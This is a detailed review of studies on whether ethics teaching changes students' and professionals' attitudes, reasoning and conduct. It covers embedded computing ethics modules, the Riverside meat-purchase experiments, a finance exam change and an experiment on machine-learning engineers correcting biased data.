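Northeastern's study of its 2021 modules, published in 2023, is the most careful of the attitude studies. Kopec and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and compared the answers of 189 students before and after the teaching. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last column shows how many students had already chosen the best possible answer before the module.

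| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Already at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design is value laden at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 24.9% |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | 64% |
| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | 50.3% |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 61.4% |
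| Check question: before enrolling, I only wanted to major in computing or a related field | 3.63 | 3.71 | |

The first three attitudes changed significantly in the intended direction. The fourth also changed in that direction, but the change could easily be due to chance. Only the first and third changed significantly more than the check question, which should not have changed.

Students agreed slightly more with the check question the second time, which suggests that some of the other rises came from a general tendency to agree more. But students disagreed more that legal choices are always morally permissible, as the module intended. This result is stronger than it looks, because a tendency to agree would have pushed their answers the other way.

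Students' answers shifted most on the statement about value-laden design, rising by an average of 0.34 points. This is equivalent to about a third of the students moving up one point and the rest not changing. That statement also had the most room for improvement, since only a quarter of students strongly agreed with it at the start. Kopec and colleagues found no sign that the changes depended on students' demographics or educational background.

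The missing comparison group matters less for a shift towards seeing design as value laden than for a general rise in concern about technology. Few students would meet that idea in an ordinary data-mining lecture, so the module is a likely cause. It is harder to know whether students deeply believed the statement or had just learned it as the point of the lesson. Kopec and colleagues avoided the module's exact wording in the survey, but an attentive student would still recognise the idea.

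Jayapal and colleagues found no significant shift in Colorado students' attitudes over a whole term. The students rated 28 statements from −3 to +3, and the researchers combined 25 of these ratings into four scores. Of the 86 students, 38 answered at the start of the term, 66 at the end and 33 both times.

| Attitude score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People should understand AI's output and control its use | 1.06 | 1.43 |
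| Designers should attend to ethical impacts throughout | 2.49 | 2.38 |
| AI should benefit all social and economic groups equally | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Trust in the technology, even at a cost to privacy or fairness | −1.57 | −1.45 |

This does not contradict Northeastern's result. With so few students, the first score's rise of 0.37 points has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a real change of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The second score started at 2.49 out of 3, so it had little room to rise. On this evidence, graduate students arrive already convinced that ethics matters in design, and course time spent persuading them would probably be better used to teach something else.

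### Confidence rises more easily

At the University of Toronto, Horton and colleagues (2022) added two ethics modules to a first-year computing course. According to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, the university's ethics teaching programme, students afterwards were significantly more interested in ethics and technology and more confident in identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues. The study deserves more weight than most because it had a comparison group, but the survey it used, EASE, measures self-efficacy and interest rather than skill.

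Farghally and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger courses at Virginia Tech. They matched each student's answers from early in the term with those from near the end. Response rates were unusually high, perhaps because students earned a little extra credit for answering.

| Students' confidence in | Data structures (444 of 570) | Algorithms (121 of 146) | Final-year project (38 of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
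| Knowing how ethical issues may arise in their career | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Identifying ethical issues in real uses of technology | Rose | No significant change | No significant change |
| Reasoning about how to address them | Rose | Rose | No significant change |
| Communicating and defending a position | Rose | Rose | No significant change |

Algorithms students also came to agree more strongly that learning about ethics is as important as learning the technical material.

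The weak result for final-year students has several possible explanations. Farghally and colleagues note that most of these students had already taken a compulsory ethics course, and think this might show that such courses work. The project students also wrote no ethics essays and only had to deal with ethical issues in their own designs. But the small class size alone could explain the difference. If answers vary equally across classes, a change among 38 students has to be about 3.4 times as large as one among 444 to reach statistical significance. Average confidence did rise on all four statements, so the result doesn't show that modules are useless for final-year students.

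The largest increases come from a single session at Duke University on a biased hiring model. Haughey and colleagues surveyed 16 students from an ethics course and 21 from a machine-learning course before and after class, using a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what bias in machine learning means | 3.3 | 4.5 | 68% |
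| I can evaluate whether a model is biased | 2.6 | 3.8 | 50% |
| I'm comfortable proposing ways to reduce bias | 2.6 | 3.7 | 45% |
| I'm prepared to contribute to discussions about fairness in AI | 3.0 | 4.0 | 51% |

The last column divides the rise by the distance between the starting score and 5, so 68% does not mean that 68% of students improved. This measure makes changes near the top of the scale look large. A rise from 4.8 to 4.9 would count as 50%, and Northeastern's rise of 0.34 on value-laden design counts as 30%.

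Haughey and colleagues report that, across all 13 statements, the machine-learning students' confidence rose by 55% of the possible amount and the ethics students' by 45%. They conclude that the module suits classes with little previous exposure to the subject. But the machine-learning students started lower, at 3.06 against 3.53, and these percentages would put both classes at roughly 4.1 to 4.2 by the end, so the session seems to have brought them to about the same level. The machine-learning students did gain more confidence in proposing ways to reduce bias (54% against 36%), probably because they already knew the programming tools.

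The results include fewer than half of the roughly 50 students in the machine-learning course and 16 of the roughly 20 in the ethics course. If students who found the session confusing were less likely to complete the second survey, the machine-learning figures are too high.

### Whether more modules help

Harvard hopes that repeated modules will form a habit. The most direct evidence on this comes from Toronto, where Horton and colleagues (2023) studied students who had taken modules in more than one course. They concluded that "more is not necessarily better" and that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain students' interest and confidence.

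This is useful for departments with few people to teach ethics. A department that can staff four modules could reasonably put one in each year and leave its other courses unchanged.

If students' confidence levels off after two modules, that does not refute Harvard's theory, which concerns whether students keep ethics in mind while absorbed in technical work. Students may continue to get better at noticing problems after their confidence stops rising. They could also stay confident long after they have forgotten how to analyse a case. To test whether more modules build the habit, researchers would have to give students who had taken different numbers of modules the same technical task and see who raises the ethical problem unprompted.

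Longer studies are rare, but *Three-Year Study Reveals AI Ethics Skills Grow Unevenly in Students* (2026), a news report from October, describes one in which students' skills in AI ethics grew unevenly. This could mean that some students improved more than others, or that some skills improved more than others. A single average for the whole class would hide either pattern. Rest's account of four separate components gives a reason to expect the second, since practice in arguing about ethical problems need not make anyone better at spotting them. The result is a lead to follow up, because a news report is a poor basis for judging how the researchers measured skills or whether they had a comparison group.

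### Tests of reasoning give mixed results

The most discouraging result comes from a Georgia Institute of Technology study, *Engineering Ethical Curricula* (Drake, Griffin and colleagues, 2005; summarised in a research digest in 2006). Three groups of students took the Defining Issues Test (DIT-2) before and after a course.

| Group | Students | Ethics teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and the Technical Professions | 129 | A full semester, taught by a philosopher |
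| Modeling in Industrial Engineering | 109 | Two lectures, two short cases in class and one case as a group lab assignment |
| Probability with Applications | 26 | None |

The students who took the full course improved slightly, by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Those who had the modules did slightly worse the second time. Neither group improved more than the students who had no ethics teaching.

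The middle group is the most relevant to anyone planning an embedded module, because its students received about as much ethics teaching as Northeastern's and received it within a technical course on building models, though these were industrial engineering models. A department could cite this group's results as a strong reason not to add such a module.

This study isn't enough reason to give up on modules. The comparison group was small. Assuming, as before, a standard deviation of 14 points on the DIT and a correlation of 0.8 between the two tests, the margin of error on the difference between the module and comparison groups is about 4 points in each direction, so the study could have missed a benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students also weren't randomly assigned, and those who sign up for a semester of ethics may differ from those in a probability class.

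Drake and colleagues attribute any improvement mainly to students' familiarity with the test. This is possible, but the centre that scores the DIT reports little evidence of practice effects, and students' scores tend to rise during university anyway. The comparison group can show that the improvement didn't require ethics teaching, but not what caused it.

The researchers also point out that the DIT measures only judgement, and only of a general kind. A student might learn to handle a conflict of interest in an engineering project without changing how they think about a famine. The researchers were already working on tests specific to science and engineering, and some of them later developed TESSE, the test of ethical sensitivity.

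Colorado's essays come closer to what machine-learning students need to do. At the start and end of the course, students read about three systems. One estimated lung damage from COVID-19, another detected depression from people's voices, and the third sorted job applicants by their CVs. For each system, the students wrote what questions, concerns or comments they would have as a reviewer. None of the three questions mentioned ethics, although the rest of the survey mentioned it often.

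A coder sorted each answer into themes such as privacy and human oversight, then scored the depth of each theme from 0 to 3. Students got a 1 for writing only that privacy is a concern, a 2 for explaining the concern in context, and a 3 for analysing a trade-off, such as privacy against accuracy.

Students explained their concerns in more depth at the end than at the start. Average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60, a small but statistically significant change, and the average rise among the 33 students who answered both times was 0.29. Students mentioned about as many themes as before, with an average of 1.69 at the start and 1.74 at the end. The improvement in depth remained when Jayapal and colleagues left out comments about building and testing the system, so it was not just technical.

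This is the best evidence so far that ethics teaching inside a machine-learning course can improve what students write about a case. It has several weaknesses:

- There was no comparison group, and a term of machine learning may have helped students write better about machine-learning systems whether or not it included ethics.
- Two of the three essays resembled the coursework. Students had predicted people's suitability for a job from interview recordings and had detected depression from speech in a team project. The average gain doesn't show whether they improved as much on the less familiar COVID-19 case.
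- Jayapal and colleagues had to drop fairness, one of the main ethical topics of the course, because coders gave the same depth score only about half the time.
- They could not tell whether students had used generative AI to write the essays. If more students did so at the end of term, depth could have risen without anyone learning more.

Agreement on the remaining themes looks better, at 54% to 98%, but these figures are not corrected for chance. The average student mentioned fewer than two of the seven themes, so most scores were zeros, and coders can easily agree that a theme is absent from an answer. They would show high agreement on rarely mentioned themes even if they disagreed about depth whenever those themes came up.

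### How large the effects are

Some of these results can be compared using effect sizes in standard deviations. The Duke and Colorado figures below were calculated from the published results. The researchers reported the other figures, including those for the KAIST version of Judgment Call with language models.

| What changed | Over what period | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Duke students' ratings on the four statements above | One session | 1.1 to 1.6 |
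| KAIST students' ratings of their own awareness and reasoning | One session | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Depth of Colorado students' essays | One term | About 0.4 |
| DIT scores after Georgia Tech's full ethics course | One semester | Less than 0.2 |
| DIT scores after Georgia Tech's modules | Part of one course | Slightly negative |
| DIT scores during university, in a dozen older studies | First to final year | 0.80 |

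Students can revise their opinion of themselves in an afternoon, so a teacher can infer little about how they would do on a test of reasoning from a large effect on a self-rating. The larger effect in the table for a single session is therefore not good evidence that one session improves a student's ethics more than an entire university education does. A department that sees a rise of 1.5 standard deviations after one session should first suspect a problem with the questionnaire.

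The 0.4 found at Colorado is a more realistic figure for a good course, but it may still be too high for a short module. Students there covered ethics in four homework assignments, a team project and several lectures. Drake and colleagues' modules were much closer in length to what most departments offer, and they had no measurable effect.

Only Drake and colleagues' figures can be compared with those of a group that had no ethics teaching. Studies of medical ethics teaching have the same problem in a milder form. Schwitzgebel's warning about researchers' hopes for their own curricula also applies, because in nearly all of these studies the people who designed or taught the material also evaluated it. Northeastern's preregistration gives some protection against this, which may help explain why its effects are among the smallest.

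### Why surveys and reasoning tests disagree

Surveys may show more improvement than tests partly because students flatter themselves, or their teachers, in their answers. This does not explain Colorado's results, where students' essays improved but the attitude survey showed no significant change.

Students' attitudes may have little to do with their reasoning. Jayapal and colleagues compared the depth of students' essays with their four attitude scores and found no significant correlations (the range was −0.12 to 0.12). Students who strongly agreed that designers should prevent harm wrote essays no deeper than those of students who agreed less. Most of the class agreed strongly, so their scores varied little, but that is also a reason not to use such a survey to find out who can reason well.

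The similarity between the measure and the lesson seems to explain more of the difference in results. Duke students rated their understanding of bias soon after a lecture on it, and the increase was very large. At Northeastern, responses shifted most on a statement close to one of the module's main messages. Colorado students wrote essays applying what they had learned, mostly to systems like those in their coursework, and the gain was modest. The modules had no benefit on the DIT, which includes a dilemma about a father stealing food and has nothing to do with industrial engineering.

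If this is right, students are learning, but they can apply little of what they learn to cases unlike the ones they studied. This would be a serious limitation, since a graduate will rarely meet the same case at work. However, the pattern comes from only a few very different studies. A better test would give the same students a familiar case, a new machine-learning case and a case from outside computing, and compare how much they improve on each.

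Students also tend to report more benefit when asked whether a module helped them than when asked to rate themselves before and after it. At Virginia Tech, most students in an algorithms class said the assignments had improved their ability to raise and reason about ethical issues. But the class's ratings of its confidence in identifying such issues did not rise significantly between the start and end of term.

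Northeastern's results show a similar contrast. After the module, students' average agreement was 4.13 out of 5 that it had improved their ability to notice ethical implications, and 4.03 that it had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers. Kopec and colleagues call these results "much more striking" than the changes in attitude. High ratings like these are also much easier to obtain, because students who enjoyed the class have reason to agree with such statements.

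Finally, in some surveys, agreement counts as progress even when a well-taught student might disagree. Average agreement rose on all 13 of Duke's statements, and Haughey and colleagues treat this as a success. One statement was that models are only as unbiased as their training data, but a student who had done the triage exercise would know that a model can also be unfair because someone chose the wrong target. Another was that existing ways of reducing bias are effective. Some students had just learned that two of those methods "have major weaknesses", so less agreement might have been the better answer for them.

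## Whether ethics teaching changes conduct after the course

Ethics teaching can sometimes change what people do. The best evidence comes from studies of philosophy students' lunch purchases and of American investment advisers, and there seems to be no equally strong evidence for people who write software. Kopec and colleagues found that Northeastern's short modules changed students' survey answers, but a survey can't measure what people do at work.

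### Lunch after a class on meat

In 2017 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, and they published the results in 2020. The courses had 1,332 students, who met weekly in small discussion sections. For one week, about half the sections discussed the ethics of eating meat and the rest discussed charitable giving. Both groups read a short article arguing for a demanding conclusion, had one 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant, and could also watch a video.

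The researchers then obtained records of what students had bought with their ID cards at campus restaurants. The students didn't know that anyone would look at these records. After excluding students who had missed the class, the researchers had records of 13,642 purchases by 495 students. The table includes only purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, because cheaper ones were mostly snacks and drinks.

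| Share of purchases containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who discussed meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Students who discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |

The first group's share fell by 6.3 percentage points, or about an eighth. Anything that affected the whole campus, such as a change of menu, should have affected the charity group too. The charity group also had the same kind of lesson, so discussing just any ethical question wasn't enough to change what people ate.

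The causal argument depends on the two groups being alike at the start. In spring, the researchers paired most sections at the same hour and opened places in them gradually, so chance largely decided which section a student joined. They couldn't do this in autumn, and only 162 of the 495 students with receipts came from the spring term. Still, both groups started with the same share of meat purchases, which is some evidence that they were alike.

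The researchers also disagreed beforehand about what would happen, which makes the result harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often.

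A second test detected no effect. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, and 10% of each group chose something vegetarian. But students used only a third of the vouchers, and the margin of error was about 6 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the receipts.

The researchers found only one student who clearly seemed to have become a vegetarian, but concluded that many students had cut back a little on meat. This reduction lasted at least several weeks.

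### The film, the teachers and the pledge

The first study left open whether students had responded to the argument or to other parts of the lesson. The optional video contained footage from factory farms, and all the teaching assistants who taught the meat sections were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested both possibilities in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023, first published online in 2021). This time all 730 students discussed meat, about half saw the video in class, and most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians.

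After the lesson, 54% of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, up from 37% at the start of term. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions. The evidence on purchases is more limited because only 113 of the students had used their cards. The researchers compared them with 226 students from outside the three courses.

| Share of all purchases containing meat | Before | After |
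|---|---|---|
| Discussion with film | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Discussion without film | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Comparison group | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The fall in meat purchases was 4 points larger with the film, but the margin of error on that difference is at least 6 points. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, the fall without the film was small enough to be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors lean towards thinking the film isn't necessary. They may be right, but the study had too few card users to settle it. Students' meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not their teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

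Classmates may matter more. At the end of the session, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The rate ranged from 5% to 79% across sections. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

The effect of one lesson can also wear off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who followed 215 economics students at Occidental College for an academic year. After about 55 minutes of teaching on meat, climate change and health, the share of the students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%. By the end of the year it was roughly back to its starting level. If ethics modules in computing work the same way, one module in the second year will have little effect by graduation, which supports Harvard's plan to repeat them.

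### From the lunch counter to the design meeting

These studies carry over poorly to a reflective module for engineers. The researchers picked meat because teaching had a good chance of changing what students ate. Students' opinions were unsettled, most philosophers who write on the subject favour eating less factory-farmed meat, and the choice comes up at every meal. The lesson also didn't have to improve what Rest called sensitivity, because someone buying a burger knows that it contains meat. An engineer who picks a target for a triage agent makes that decision once, usually with colleagues, and may not notice that it is an ethical decision.

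The assigned reading also told students what to do. A reflective module is supposed to leave the conclusion open, so a researcher who observed its graduates at work would often have no agreed way to tell whether their conduct had improved.

Students in the charity lesson read that they should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Afterwards, they were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, averaging −0.33 compared with 0.04 on a scale from −3 to +3. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors suggest that some students may have reacted against the challenge. The charity lesson had much the same format as the meat lesson, so a teacher can't assume that a format that works for one topic will work for another.

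Attitude surveys were also a poor guide to conduct in the first study. Students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical had a correlation of only −0.13 with the share of their later purchases that contained meat, and a stated plan to choose other food had a correlation of only −0.22. These correlations explain about 2% and 5% of the variation in purchases. A computing course may therefore shift attitudes with very little effect on conduct, or change what some students do without shifting their attitudes.

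### An exam with less ethics in it

The other strong study concerns people at work. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used a change to the Series 66, an exam that American financial representatives take to qualify as investment advisers. Until the end of 2009, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, including the duty to put the client's interest first, and 20% covered technical material. From January 2010, the two parts counted for 50% each. The technical topics in the new outline, NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), include financial ratios, net present value and types of risk.

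The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and year, but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. For example, if 80 in every 10,000 advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct in a given year, 60 in every 10,000 otherwise similar advisers with the older one would do so.

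This supports a causal reading because regulators changed the exam for everybody at once and for an unrelated reason, in response to calls for more technical training (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*). Comparing colleagues at the same firm also removes many of the differences between honest and dishonest employers, and the comparison took account of qualifications and experience (MIT Sloan, 2019, *Can ethics be taught?*).

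The researchers measured misconduct using a public database, BrokerCheck, rather than advisers' opinions of themselves. It records such things as customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and court cases, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Can Ethics Be Taught*, but misses misconduct that nobody reported. The design is also weaker than random assignment, because people who qualified before 2010 belong to a slightly different generation from those who qualified later, and may differ in unrecorded ways. Kowaleski and his co-authors considered whether the change had altered who became an adviser, and concluded that this could not explain the whole effect.

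The older exam seems to have affected what advisers considered acceptable as well as what they knew. Advisers who passed it might have broken fewer rules by accident because it taught more rules, so the researchers looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which nobody needs an exam to recognise as wrong. They found a similar pattern.

The effect was strongest among the least experienced advisers, and weak or absent among those with misconduct already on their records. It was also weaker in firms where misconduct was common. The first result is encouraging for universities, since most students have little professional experience. The last suggests that a first employer where misconduct is common could undo much of what a course achieves.

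Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave an employer hit by scandal. At Wells Fargo, which was found in 2016 to have opened millions of fake accounts, they were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, a rise in such departures one year predicted a greater chance of scandal at the firm the next. Leaving is good conduct, but it may not improve the firm. Roddel (2019), in *Can ethics be taught?*, quotes Kowaleski's view that this pattern points to "the self-reinforcing nature of corporate culture", presumably because those who remain are less likely to object.

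A machine-learning department should be careful about applying this result to its own teaching. Even the newer exam gave half its weight to rules and ethics, so the study compares more ethics with less and doesn't show what happens to people who get none. Advisers also have to pass the exam to get their licence, owe a legal duty to clients, and have a public record that follows them between jobs. Most machine-learning engineers have no equivalent of the licence or the record, and an essay worth a few percent of a grade is a much weaker reason to study. The result is better evidence for compulsory, examined teaching about specific duties than for open-ended reflection. A department that wanted to follow this approach would put ethics questions in the final exam.

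Testing ethics also has a drawback, because every ethics question displaces a technical one. Sutherland acknowledges that advisers who passed the newer exam may give better financial advice, but the study did not measure the quality of their advice.

### Students on work placements

The closest evidence in computing comes from a study at the University of Toronto, where many students work in an industrial or research job during their degree. In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether students on placements were better at recognising ethical issues, and whether they thought the modules had helped them handle those issues. They conclude that modules can have such effects, but the question needs more research.

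The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* gives examples of what students say they did. One paid for accessibility features that the job hadn't called for. Another, working as a data engineer, recognised that some of the data was personal and handled it more carefully. A third felt better able to put concerns into words. The first two are the kind of result an ethics teacher hopes for, but the institute helps run the programme and chose these quotations to show its impact.

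The institute also says that it compares students who took modules with a control group, including during placements, which is more than most universities do. But students' ability to recognize ethical problems is hard to measure by asking them, because they can't report problems they overlooked. Students who report more problems may be more observant, but they may also have learned to call ordinary problems ethical, or work somewhere with more ethical problems.

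A comparison group that did not take the course is especially important because students also learn ethics at work. Howland, Kim and Jesiek (2022), in *Senior Engineering Students’ Reflection on Their Learning of Ethics and Morality*, interviewed 33 final-year engineering students at three American universities about what had shaped their ethical views. Internships and similar jobs came up in 26 interviews, coursework in 24 and family in 22. If students return from an internship more alert to ethical problems, the internship may have caused the change rather than the course.

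People's memories of which course helped them are not much firmer evidence. Howland and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which two-thirds of engineering alumni said that a service-learning programme at Purdue University had contributed to their ability to recognise ethical issues at work. They also cite a 2019 study in which 8 of 21 final-year students could not name any course that had been meaningful to their understanding of social responsibility. The alumni were asked about a particular programme, which made it easier for them to give that programme credit.

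### What students look for in a job

Abdalla and colleagues treat the job search as the first real test of what computing students learned about ethics. Of their 129 respondents, 90 were in their fourth year or had recently graduated. The survey asked respondents to rank six considerations and let them add another.

| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
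| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethical concerns ranked last of the six, but students who rank them low may still rule out some employers. For example, a student could choose a job mostly on pay and still refuse to work on weapons.

About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When respondents' applications conflicted with their concerns, the survey gave examples of what the company had done. Depending on the issue, 50% to 83% had already been at least partly aware of these examples. Only 55% of those with a conflict said the information made them less likely to apply.

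Applying for a job is a fairly weak test of conduct, though, because it takes little effort and doesn't commit the applicant to anything. One respondent said that a company's cloud services for the military wouldn't stop them from applying but "would be a factor in accepting a role". Job offers that students turned down would be better evidence.

Abdalla and colleagues also checked the degree requirements at universities that accounted for about 83% of the sample. Of these universities, 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the rest had compulsory modules. The study had no untaught group, so it shows a gap between students' values and their choices but not whether the teaching failed. Students without any ethics teaching might have ranked ethics just as low, or cared less about the issues to begin with.

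Comparing universities within the sample wouldn't solve this. At Waterloo and Toronto combined, 83% of respondents had applied to one of the five companies, compared with 40% at Queen's. Toronto runs one of the best-known module programmes, but the big companies also recruit actively there and at Waterloo, and both universities have a more competitive culture than Queen's. These differences could easily hide any effect of the teaching.

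### How students explain the conflict

Respondents most often explained why they were not more concerned through what psychologists call moral disengagement, which 18% of them used. People who do this separate their actions from their moral standards to keep a good opinion of themselves, for example by playing down the harm or shifting responsibility to someone else. One respondent dismissed mass data collection with "what's the worst they could do to me?"

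Explanations for applying anyway varied with the issue. The last column of the table adds a question that a teacher could ask in reply.

| Concern | Common explanation | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | It depends on what my team does | What would you do if the company moved you to another team? |
| Exploitative working conditions | I'd never find a job if I excluded these companies | Are some of them worse than others? |
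| Invasion of privacy | The salary, prestige and career opportunities matter more | How much less pay would you accept to avoid it? |
| Harm to users' mental health | Users, lawmakers or society are responsible | Who decided how the product would hold users' attention? |

Some of these explanations are more defensible than others. Building a payroll system for a company with military contracts differs from building its weapons, and a student who says so may be making a reasonable moral distinction. Abdalla and colleagues, however, read such answers as a sign that students will overlook in practice what they condemn in theory. It is hard to tell from a survey which interpretation is right, but a teacher can find out by asking which projects the student would refuse.

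Students also argued that if they turned the job down, somebody else would take it. This argument deserves a proper answer in class because it is often true. But it doesn't make the job right, and a student who relies on it should be able to say what they would do in the job that their replacement wouldn't.

### The pressure to take any job

Abdalla and colleagues attribute much of this to economic pressure. Canadian respondents in particular described being desperate for work. One said they would be "so grateful to have any type of computing science job at all", and another said they would accept an internship from Satan to avoid becoming homeless. The researchers cite Canada's 14.5% youth unemployment rate, which they describe as a record, and a downturn in the American technology sector. Americans more often talked about the rewards, and one said that applying depended on "how much they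 are willing to buy my morals from me".

The researchers don't think the economy explains everything. Many students choose computing for the money, so they might have put pay first in a good year too. Only repeated surveys could show whether they would. But the researchers say that ethics education is not to blame for students' apathy, and that it will probably achieve most when students have real alternatives. They suggest supporting graduates who want to work for governments or charities, much as some schemes forgive the loans of lawyers in public service. The advisers who left Wells Fargo had an advantage over these graduates because they already had experience and a qualification to offer their next employer.

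Teachers can still change the course itself. Abdalla and colleagues read ethics syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as future workers with responsibilities of their own. They recommend presenting students with realistic dilemmas, such as those in a job search, before they face them. Before the recruiting season, a teacher could have each student write down one kind of work they would refuse and what they would say if a recruiter offered it.

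It might also help to show students what their classmates think. About 30% of respondents were concerned about military use of their work, but only 17% thought their field shared the concern. For privacy, 22% were strongly concerned and 1% thought the field was. The comparison is loose because each respondent had to pick one view to represent a whole field, but it suggests that worried students underestimate how many others share their concern. An anonymous poll in class takes five minutes, and after the Riverside pledge it seems worth testing whether students act differently once they know that others agree with them.

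## What training does for engineers who build models

A company that wants fairer models can remind its engineers about bias, give them a technical guide, send them to a workshop or provide better data. In the best experiment on this question, better data reduced bias the most, and most of the engineers who received a guide to correcting bias didn't follow it. Google's ethics workshops have reached about 1,000 people, but nobody has formally measured their effects.

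### Four versions of one assignment

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine-learning engineers build models to predict people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. The data came from an OECD survey in which adults take a standardised test, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. Each engineer trained a model on a sample of this data, then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people. The researchers could therefore judge the engineers by their 8.2 million predictions rather than by a questionnaire.

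Calling the participants in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) "engineers" slightly overstates their experience. About 80% were students in a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. These students had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, although 31% had already worked as software engineers for a well-known company. The other participants were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua hoped for 200 freelancers when they registered their plan for the trial, but the study ended up with 60. With about 15 freelancers in each of the four groups, there were too few to show much about experienced engineers on their own.

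A computer assigned each person to a group at random.

| Group | Training data | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Skewed sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guide | Skewed sample | The same reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample |

The skewed sample fitted social stereotypes about who is good at maths, so a model trained on it would tend to underrate women. Companies often have data like this because they use whatever records are easiest to get.

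Within each group, the researchers also varied the incentives. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement. To test the finished models for discrimination, the researchers entered the same applicant twice and changed only the gender, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from how the model used gender.

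### What changed the models

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and engineers with the representative sample built less biased models. Two-thirds of this benefit came from the data itself. The other third came from the engineers, who, when they had better data, spent more hours on the task and responded more to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues think this is because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. So a company that gives its engineers poor data may also get less effort from them.

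The reminder made models more accurate, mainly by reducing variance, the scatter in the predictions. It had much less effect on bias, a consistent error in one direction. In this invented example, five engineers without the reminder and five with it predict the score of the same woman, who actually scored 270.

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 230, 250, 260, 270, 290 | 250, 255, 260, 265, 270 |
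| Average prediction | 260 | 260 |
| Bias (average prediction minus true score) | −10 | −10 |
| Variance | 400 | 50 |
| Average squared error (bias² + variance) | 500 | 150 |

The average squared error falls by 70%, but the engineers still underrate the woman by 10 points on average. A company that measured only accuracy would think its reminder had solved the problem.

This suggests that awareness is not enough. The reminder partly replaced what Rest called sensitivity, since engineers no longer had to think of bias themselves. They still had to work out how the sample was skewed and what to do about it.

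The guide was supposed to help with that, and engineers who understood it did reduce bias. But most engineers in this group didn't follow the advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their plan that programmers might not understand the techniques, or might ignore or misapply them.

One common correction gives more weight to the kinds of people a sample underrepresents. Suppose half of all women would do well on the test, but the sample contains 20 women who did well and 80 who did badly. Counting each woman who did well 2.5 times and each who did badly 0.625 times restores the balance. The arithmetic is easy, but the engineer needs some idea of the true proportions and can't get it from the skewed sample. A bad guess can make the model worse.

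The success of the engineers who understood the guide is also weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. The researchers randomized only who received the guide, so those who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with and might have built fairer models without it.

Longer training might still work, because practising a method with a teacher who can point out mistakes is very different from reading a short paper before a deadline. A sensible next experiment would compare a group given only the guide with a group given the guide and an hour of supervised practice.

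The experiment also made fairness unusually easy to pursue. The researchers tested every model on a representative sample, so an engineer who corrected the bias could expect a better score. If an employer tests its models on more of the same skewed data, that correction may seem to reduce accuracy, and the engineer will have to defend it to a manager.

### Whether different engineers build different models

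Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they were women, belonged to a minority, or scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. These results don't support the popular theory that biased models come from biased programmers. Only about 20 of the engineers (roughly 5%) were Black or Latino, so the study can't show much about them in particular.

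Mixed teams could still help. Averaging predictions from a man's model and a woman's model worked better than averaging predictions from two men's models, because the two men's models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

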